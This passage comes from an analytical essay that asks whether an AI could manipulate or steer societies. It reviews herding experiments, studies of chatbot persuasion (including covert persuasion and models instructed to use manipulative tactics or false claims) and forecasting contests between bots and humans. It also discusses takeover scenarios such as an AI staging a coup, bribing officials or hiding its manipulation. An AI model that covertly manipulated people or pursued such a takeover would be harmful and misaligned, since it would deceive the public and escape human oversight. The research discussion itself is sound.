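If adjusting is free, the firm needs to see only one period ahead. For the case where it isn't, Millner and Heyen imagined that the firm had a limited amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts for different distances. They calculated that it should put most of that accuracy into forecasts for the next four periods. Even if adjusting were very expensive, it should put very little into forecasts for anything more than ten periods away. This held when the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future. Distant events eventually become close, and by then a good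 short-range forecast will have corrected the old long-range one.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Nothing the firm does affects θ.
- A mistake of a given size always costs the same, so no situation is especially disastrous.
- Learning about one period reveals nothing about the others.
- The firm can always adjust again.

Millner and Heyen say that their conclusions apply to individuals and firms, but less to large entities whose actions affect the uncertainties they face. Their model is therefore more about adapting to events than steering them, and it fits an AI that waits for a war better than one that starts a war. In an American Economic Association summary of the work, Millner advises decision-makers to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust," but adjusting is usually impossible for someone whose coup has just failed.

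### Making hits to order

Researchers can rarely rerun a society, but one experiment in effect ran the same small market eight times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world, and visitors never saw the counts from other worlds.

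When people could see the counts, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity than when it arranged them at random. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example, in the New York Times, of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

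Salganik and colleagues concluded that such markets have "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes", however much skill or information a forecaster has. That seems right for a forecaster who must predict before the first visitor arrives and knows only what visitors are like in general. A forecaster might do better by knowing each visitor's tastes and the order in which they would arrive, or by waiting to see which songs took an early lead.

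Salganik and Watts then tried to influence the market themselves, in an experiment with 12,207 participants reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They let a genuine ranking form, then inverted it for some of the later visitors. They gave the most popular song the download count of the least popular, the second most popular that of the second least popular, and so on. After that, they added visitors' real downloads to the false counts.

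For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the best songs recovered over time, so the inverted ranking did not hold for the market as a whole. Visitors who saw the false counts also downloaded fewer songs. People's tendency to copy one another made hits unpredictable, but the researchers used that same tendency to change which songs succeeded. However, they owned the website, could rewrite every count at once, and faced no objections from the bands. A promoter with one song to sell would have none of these advantages.

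*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better product can recover. Some people ignore popularity and choose what is best, and their choices then encourage others to do the same. How long this takes depends on how many such people there are. Imagine a market with two songs, in which a fraction *q* of visitors always choose the better one and everyone else copies a random earlier download. If the worse song begins with a share *w₀* of *n₀* downloads, then by the time there are *n* downloads its share is about:

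> w = w₀ (n₀ / n)^q

Suppose a false start gives the worse song 90% of the downloads. If half of the visitors choose on quality, the worse song loses its lead once total downloads have slightly more than tripled. If only one visitor in ten does, it keeps its lead until total downloads have grown more than 350-fold. The better song eventually wins in both cases, but that might not matter to a promoter who needed the false lead for only a month.

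Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested a much smaller push on a real news website where readers could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or neither. According to MIT News, a fake up-vote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely than usual to vote it up, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average.

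Fake down-votes also attracted further down-votes, but other readers responded by voting the comments up. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that these two reactions cancelled out in the long run. He and his colleagues found little sign that the fake votes had merely attracted voters who were more favourable, so some readers probably did change their opinions. Fake up-votes attracted further up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. Watts suggested that readers of this site might be inclined to be positive, in which case the effect of fake down-votes could last longer elsewhere.

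A 25% higher rating is a large effect for one vote, but it is an average over many comments. Someone who needed a particular comment to finish at the top of the page could not have relied on that vote.

### What changes when people push back

People exploited herding long before websites existed. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* mentions claques, who were paid to applaud or heckle at theatres, and shill bidders, who place fake bids to raise the price at an auction. Once people know about such tricks, they can discount loud applause or ban fake bidding. The sceptic's main objection to comparing societies with physical systems is that a metal ribbon can't learn how it is being controlled and respond.

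A controller that faces opposition may need more power rather than better predictions. If two people share a room, and one sets a heater to 24°C while the other sets an air conditioner to 18°C, the temperature will depend mostly on which machine is more powerful. A better weather forecast wouldn't help either person much. Likewise, an AI facing organised opponents might need more money or more allies, and greater intelligence would help only to the extent that it helped the AI get them. A defender of the manipulation claim can answer that a superintelligence would hide what it was doing, so nobody would push back. The fake up-votes may have worked partly because readers did not notice them or did not mind. But a campaign to take over a government would affect many more people, and some of them would have strong reasons to investigate.

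Feedback from a society is also slow. A website can show the effect of a user's vote within hours, but a new policy may take years to show results, and an AI that thinks faster must still wait for the next election. It could watch opinion polls in the meantime, but these are less reliable guides to the outcome because people who say in March that they like a candidate may not vote in November.

Many interventions are also hard to repeat. The pond manager loses little if she misses a chance to control the population, because it will eventually come near 0.744 again. But a failed bribe may lead to an arrest and stricter rules, making the next attempt harder. An AI could make many attempts in different places, but as with the hundred officials, each attempt gives somebody a chance to report it.

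None of these obstacles shows that steering a society is impossible. They are reasons to expect it to become harder as the task gets longer and the opposition gets stronger, and researchers could measure this. Suppose an agent names an outcome in advance. Let *T* be the time until we check whether it has happened, and *k* the strength of the opposition. Then:

> influence(T, k) = P(outcome at T if the agent acts) − P(outcome at T if it does not)

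The opponents and their resources have to be the same in both cases. The agent also has to name the outcome in advance, because in a chaotic system almost any push eventually changes a great deal. A butterfly's wingbeat, for example, might alter a whole season's weather without making a chosen day any more likely to be dry.

If the unpredictability claim is right, an agent's influence over a chosen outcome should fall towards zero as *T* and *k* grow, and making the agent more intelligent should help very little. If the manipulation claim is right, influence should fall more slowly for more capable agents, and hardly at all for a superintelligence. Agents that can keep intervening need a separate test from agents that act only once, because the manipulation claim doesn't require the effect of a single intervention to last. The experiments with songs and votes tested only the easiest conditions,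 with a single intervention and no organised opponent.

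## What persuasion experiments show

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers pay people to rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A random half then discuss it with someone who tries to change their mind, while the rest chat about an unrelated topic. Everyone rates the statement again, and the difference between the two groups' average final ratings is the effect of the persuasive conversation.

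This design tests the mildest form of the manipulation claim, that an AI could shift someone's opinion in one conversation by more than the best human persuaders can. It is a much better test than the AI-box games because it has a comparison group and nobody can report only the sessions that went well. But the participants have agreed to have the conversation, they lose nothing by changing their minds, and nobody argues the other side.

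### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with humans so far. The researchers ran four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, and published their plans for each before collecting the data. Three experiments measured opinions on ten questions of British policy, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The chatbots were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

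The researchers also tried hard to find people who could win. They recruited ordinary members of the public through a website for paid research, then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and kept roughly the best tenth. Next they recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy questions themselves. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

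| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 more per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 more per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
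| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; the same prizes; a week's notice of the questions | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £10 more per conversation; 8 more hours of training | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily have been due to chance.

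An average might hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with about 14 for the AI.

This result is the strongest available evidence for superhuman persuasion. Anyone who thought the best humans were already close to the limit for changing opinions should have considered it unlikely. It doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though, because that was about people acting against their own interests, and agreeing with a different policy requires no sacrifice.

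Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, as might friends or doctors whom the listener already trusts. The human persuaders also had to type everything, and speech might suit people better. These doubts are reasonable, but each needs its own evidence, since the coached debaters had also seemed likely to catch up and did not.

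The result also falls far short of control. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human groups.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

The evidence so far suggests that AI gains little persuasive power from tailoring its arguments to each person, despite a popular fear that it will find and exploit private weaknesses. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Giving the models personal details about the listener added less than half a point on average. Telling them to present plenty of facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Models told to use facts moved opinions by 10.6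 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could.

Training after the initial stage also affected how persuasive models were. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different further training, differed by 3.5 points. Making a model ten times larger, measured by the computing power used to train it, added only about 1.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best. When this model chose the replies, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

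These gains came with a loss of accuracy. When researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The 2026 experiments with debaters also suggest that the number of claims matters for persuasion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to notice inaccuracy, because the share of false claims they heard had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had lied.

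In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tried to measure manipulation directly, in the sense of deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in one condition, and in another gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. People in a control group read cards that favoured one side.

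In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% when it did not. But the extra manipulation usually made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, possibly because the model used them on people who were already resisting.

A sceptic can conclude that present chatbots persuade by arguing at length, which is a familiar and limited kind of power. A believer can answer that current models are clumsy manipulators, and that these experiments gave them few personal details compared with what an assistant learns from years of someone's messages. Researchers can test this answer, because it predicts that much richer personal information will make models more persuasive. Arguing at length is also not entirely fair, since a listener who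 can't tell true claims from false ones, and is moved by the number of them, is not exercising much judgement.

### The tie at human speed

The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared in a condition where Hackenburg and colleagues held it to about the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the estimated difference between the AI's effect and that of the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The number of claims the AI made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

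One reading of the tie is that persuasion has a ceiling at the human level. The machine was no more persuasive per word than a well-trained person, so it had apparently not found any method that good debaters lack.

The other reading is that speed is the AI's advantage, and that taking it away makes the contest meaningless. A campaign that uses an AI has no reason to slow it down. A chess engine would also play much worse if it had to examine positions at a human pace, but that wouldn't show that humans are as good at chess.

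The second reading seems right about who would win, and the first seems right about how. The unrestricted AI was about four points above the best humans, so any ceiling on persuasion in text conversations must be higher than their level. There may still be a ceiling on how persuasive a single claim can be. If so, an AI can become more persuasive only by making more claims, and it will eventually be limited by how much the listener can take in. At 294 words each, the six replies in a typical conversation already take over seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed, which is about half of the conversation's total time.

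The experiment can't settle this, because the restriction reduced length, speed and the number of claims together. The researchers also limited length only by telling models that normally write at length to be brief. A model trained to persuade in fifty words might have beaten the debaters at their own pace, which would be strong evidence against the ceiling.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison also allows humans to work in teams with simple tools. The experiment prevented pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Five debaters sharing a file of prepared paragraphs could send far more than 54 words at a time, but nobody seems to have tested such a team. If it caught up with the AI, that would show that people can copy the AI's advantage fairly easily.

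### Eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot

A real persuader has to find someone willing to discuss the right subject for ten minutes, but in all these experiments the researchers supplied that person. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured what happens without that help.

Researchers built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT and invited registered American voters to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only at a natural opening. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them had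 a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month moved in the intended direction by about 1 percentage point in the covert group, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

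After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the home page, but by the end 40% still had not been in such a conversation and so had never seen the argument.

It is tempting to blame the whole difference on these missing listeners. But the numbers suggest otherwise. Being in the covert group raised the proportion of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the covert effect came entirely from them, then:

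> effect on the whole group = proportion reached × effect on those reached

> 0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

If everyone who was reached had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the effect on the group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. So the people who weren't reached account for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five is there because even the people who heard the argument barely moved.

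The covert argument was short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. It came up while the user was thinking about something else, and often weeks before the final survey. The chatbot talked with users for eight weeks but rarely had their attention on the subject it was arguing about. Access to an audience therefore requires attention as well as time. Conversational skill is of little use when the argument is only two sentences long and the listener is distracted.

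This result favours sceptics of the claim that an AI could change the opinions of a whole population. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, says that AI skewing elections by mass persuasion "isn't even close". The campaign achieved very little even though nobody opposed it and the researchers had chosen a subject on which opinions should be easy to change. The chatbot would have had fewer chances to persuade people on other subjects. Abortion, for example, came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

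Someone who believes in superhuman manipulation could object that the chatbot was deliberately gentle and had no special training in persuasion. A company could make its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, but Velez and colleagues expect that users would notice. People in the covert group were already slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A much more capable AI might find better openings without being noticed, but more exposure alone did not help here. Users whose earlier conversations suggested more openings heard the argument over twice as often as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further.

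Someone who believes in superhuman manipulation could also argue that a clever AI would work openly, by offering a frank conversation to anyone who wanted one. Such conversations do persuade people, but the AI would first have to get people to accept the offer. The experiments avoided this problem by paying participants.

### How long the effects last

Opinions changed by a chatbot drift back, though not always completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In later work, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

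How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. It is irrelevant for a vote the next day. An AI that needed public support for five years would have to keep talking to people, and it is unclear how well that works. The covert chatbot's effect showed no sign of building up from week to week, but nobody has tested months of repeated open conversations. If these had a cumulative effect, the fading would be much less reassuring.

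### Whether anyone acted against their own interest

Because stating an opinion takes little effort, researchers have begun to measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

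Telling the AI to give information about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective at getting people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI was therefore mostly getting people to do something they agreed with, which is useful to a campaigner but close to the opposite of making them act against their interests.

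In a donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity, and others talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The AI's lead is clear, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

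Whether giving to charity goes against a person's interest depends on what counts as their interest. If it is only their bank balance, every gift goes against it, including gifts people make without any persuasion. On any broader view, someone who gives 20p to help children and is glad of it has lost nothing that matters to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the test with a £20 bonus applies more strongly to £1. The experiment shows that an AI can beat professionals at getting people to give small sums to a good cause. It would be better evidence that people were persuaded to act against their interest if donors later regretted giving. When participants were offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave no detectably larger share of it than the others. That suggests the conversation had not made them lastingly more generous, but it doesn't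 show that they felt tricked.

Another experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), involved a larger sum and found no clear effect of AI advice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who got no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Yet participants rated the chatbot's advice as considerably more convincing than the human advice, so how persuasive advice feels may be a poor guide to whether it changes decisions.

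Nobody had told this chatbot to persuade anyone, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted, so the result doesn't show that people stop yielding when real money is involved. When the researchers asked the same model what it would do with the £97, it chose to give everything to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged only £36.70. Testing whether the size of the sum matters would require repeating the experiment with a chatbot that was trying to raise as much as possible.

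The DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing ordinary self-interest, because some people could stake a small bonus on an investment plan they had discussed with the AI. They were more likely to stake it than people who had only read the cards. But the researchers told them that the stake might double, stay the same or halve. If those results were equally likely, £1 would become about £1.17 on average, so staking the bonus might have been sensible. In the health experiments, people could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement, and there the AI had no detectable advantage over the cards.

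*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their prediction about persuasion is "already being falsified". It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates, along with reports linking chatbots to suicides. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't bear on the prediction. The deaths are the right kind of outcome, since they were clearly against the person's interest. The reports are a good reason to worry about chatbots and vulnerable users, but they are a poor test of whether AI outperforms trained humans, because we can't tell from them how many of these people would have come to harm anyway, or whether a human with the same access would have had less influence.

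The prediction is also awkward to test because Akbulut and colleagues, like other researchers, consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm. Believers can fairly complain if sceptics will accept only evidence that no ethics committee would allow researchers to collect. A harmless compromise would be to test whether an AI can persuade people to choose £5 for themselves over £10 more often than a skilled human can. Nobody else would receive the difference, so generosity would be an unlikely explanation for choosing the smaller sum.

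### Warnings, opponents and political outcomes

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) comes closest to testing people who expect an attempt to influence them. Before 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot, the researchers warned some of them that such systems may have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about half. Adding to the warning which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference.

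The experiment doesn't show how well people can resist manipulation when they are trained or have a strong reason to. A short warning halved the effect, so a sceptic can expect serious training to reduce it further. A believer will notice that half the effect survived even among people who had just read that the chatbot might try to manipulate them. But these people had no particular reason to resist, as nothing bad would happen if they changed their minds. The AI-box gatekeepers at least had a prize to lose and had firmly resolved to refuse.

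Nobody has yet run a controlled experiment on forewarned people with a great deal to lose. The claim that an AI could sway a chosen individual who expects the attempt is about people like a bank manager who knows that an AI is trying to get her to open the vault and who would lose her job if she did. Shifts of a few points in opinions on housing policy are very little evidence either way about whether the AI would succeed.

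These experiments also lack organised opposition. The persuader has the listener to itself, and researchers measure opinions before anyone else can reply. In a real campaign, a rival could point out false claims, which might hurt an AI that relies on making many of them. The rival could also use an equally persuasive AI, and their effects might largely cancel out. Believers in superhuman manipulation would expect the more capable system to win, but no experiment has had two AIs compete for the same voters over weeks.

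No one has tested whether an AI can bring about a political outcome named in advance, such as getting a particular law passed or a minister removed. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on individuals only partly address the manipulation of groups and societies. The petition experiments come closest to politics, but the researchers counted signatures, and a petition for nuclear disarmament leads to disarmament only if someone in government acts on it.

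## What forecasting tests show

A campaigner who wants a minister to act on a petition needs to predict roughly what the minister will do next. If society is as unpredictable as the sceptics claim, the campaigner's guesses will often be wrong, however clever she is. Researchers have looked for this limit on prediction in two ways. Some have applied powerful methods to large amounts of data about people and measured how much they could predict. Others have asked humans and AIs to forecast the same events and compared their scores.

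### Predicting a child's grades

The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues reported in 2020, measured how well researchers could predict people's lives. It used a survey that followed more than 4,000 American families with a child born around 2000. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, 160 teams received data from the child's birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15.

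One of these outcomes was the child's average grade at school. The teams had 12,942 pieces of survey information to work with, and could see the grades of 2,121 children. The organisers kept back the grades of other children and scored the predictions on those:

> R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average every time)

An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. The best result for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average grade for every child.

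Accuracy was also low for the other five outcomes. One of these was eviction, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. Someone who knew nothing about the families could therefore be right about 94% of the time by predicting that none would be evicted, so the organisers measured improvement over a simple guess. In October 2026, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* reported similarly poor results for far more outcomes, with machine learning doing little better than a simple procedure.

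An R² of 0.19 shows that at most 81% of the variation in grades is irreducible for a forecaster who has these survey answers. As with the pollster's errors, a poor score sets only an upper limit on the irreducible part, so the true figure could be 70% or 20%.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the most accurate algorithm had predicted. The main interviewer did not know which children these were.

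Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could supervise him, to the basement, where he often played video games. Bella started to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was small. At age 9, Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the most negative answer available, but it didn't show that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

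Lundberg and colleagues count all four as sources of irreducible error, meaning error that no method could remove using the survey's answers. A predictor with more information could have removed some of it. The survey could have asked about the neighbour or offered Hennessey a wider choice of answers, and anyone still watching Charles at 15 would have noticed the basement. Only the death of Bella's father looks hard to foresee even with excellent information. We can't tell from the interviews how common each kind of obstacle is, because people who know how a story ended can usually think of a reason for it.

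The algorithms also had too few children to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 answers were a plain yes or no, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived. Asking more questions would capture more things like Lola's neighbour but make this problem worse. The interviews revealed no short list of extra questions that would have helped much. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect low accuracy to be normal when researchers predict lives from surveys, except over very short periods or when a person's past result is a good guide to the next one.

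That seems a reasonable expectation about surveys, but it may not apply to an AI that could read a family's messages or a child's schoolwork. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* gives a small example of what new material can add. Language models analysed essays by British people born in 1958 and predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. An algorithm limited to tick-box answers could not have used the essays.

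### Predicting which posts will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used far more data in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They collected 852 million tweets containing links, posted by about 51 million users in February 2015, and predicted how many retweets each would get. They trained their model on the first three weeks of the month and tested it on the last week.

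Information about a tweet's content was almost useless for predicting its success, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised the R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the success of the user's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete information. Adding everything else made hardly any difference, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as the full model.

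Martin and colleagues think this pattern suggests that much of the remaining variation is intrinsic randomness, although they accept that new data or better models might improve the predictions. The pattern is some evidence of a limit, but it can also arise when all the available clues are of the same kind. An earlier group reached an R² of only about 0.34, which turned out not to be the limit.

They also built an artificial network of 7 million users in which they could calculate the best possible prediction. With perfect knowledge of the network and of each post's appeal, a forecaster could sometimes do much better than any real model had. But slight errors in judging a post's appeal, or slight differences in appeal between posts, considerably lowered the best possible accuracy. They concluded that realistic limits are probably not far from the accuracy they had achieved on Twitter.

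As in the pinball calculation, the limit follows from known rules, but here the researchers chose the rules. In their network, each user passes a post on with a fixed probability, so the outcome is partly random by design. Real users have reasons for retweeting, and a better-informed observer might know some of them.

Martin and colleagues also allowed only information available before anyone had seen the tweet. Predictions improve a lot if the forecaster can first watch how a post does early on, which they call "peeking". They reasonably excluded it, since peeking can't tell anyone how to write a successful tweet. But someone trying to steer events can peek constantly, so a limit on predictions made in advance matters less to them.

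None of these researchers compared AI with skilled human forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about that comparison, so testing it requires AI and the forecasters to answer the same questions.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a single result rarely shows whether a probability was sensible. A common solution is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

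> Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

This table uses figures from Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). It shows the chance that Good Judgment and Polymarket each gave the Democratic candidate in four races on the day before the election. Democrats won all four. Good Judgment is a company that sells the predictions of superforecasters, people whose forecasts of world events have repeatedly been among the most accurate in scored tournaments. Polymarket is a betting site where the price of a bet serves as a probability.

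| Race | Superforecasters | Their Brier score | Polymarket | Its Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Kansas | 55% | 0.203 | 53% | 0.221 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Average | | 0.120 | | 0.169 |

Good Judgment highlighted these races because the superforecasters did well in them. Across all 16 races it scored, the averages were closer, at 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Those figures assumed that the Democrat would win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. One race could change both averages by more than the gap between them, so a useful comparison needs many questions.

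A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 0.21 on average. So a score of 0.21 could be the best achievable on one set of questions and poor on another.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares two forecasters directly with what it calls a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, this depends on the probability that each side gave to whatever actually happened:

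> head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / humans' probability)

Suppose the bots give an event an 80% chance and the humans give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about +13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about −41, because they gave that outcome a 20% chance and the humans gave it 30%. The score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well.

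### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has used this score six times to compare a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters. The bots are programs that look up information about a question, query one or more language models and submit a forecast. The professionals have excellent records on the site.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring 2026 round. Ten professionals and the bots answered 99 of the same questions, on subjects such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries and American petrol prices. Metaculus chose ten bots for the bot team by their performance on a separate set of questions, then combined each team's answers into one forecast. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' answers.

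| Round | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to +6 |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what actually happened than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave about 0.3% less.

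The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The interval in the table is derived from that p-value. It rules out a human lead as large as those of 2025, but either side could still be several points better.

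Some professionals still look stronger than any single bot. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Luck affects this ranking more than it affects the comparison of teams. The ranking may also overstate the professionals' skill, because in the spring round they could read one another's forecasts and comments, while each bot worked alone. But the bots' near-tie depended on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

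Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but he is cautious about the Cup, comparing it to an exhibition match.

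### Parity on ForecastBench

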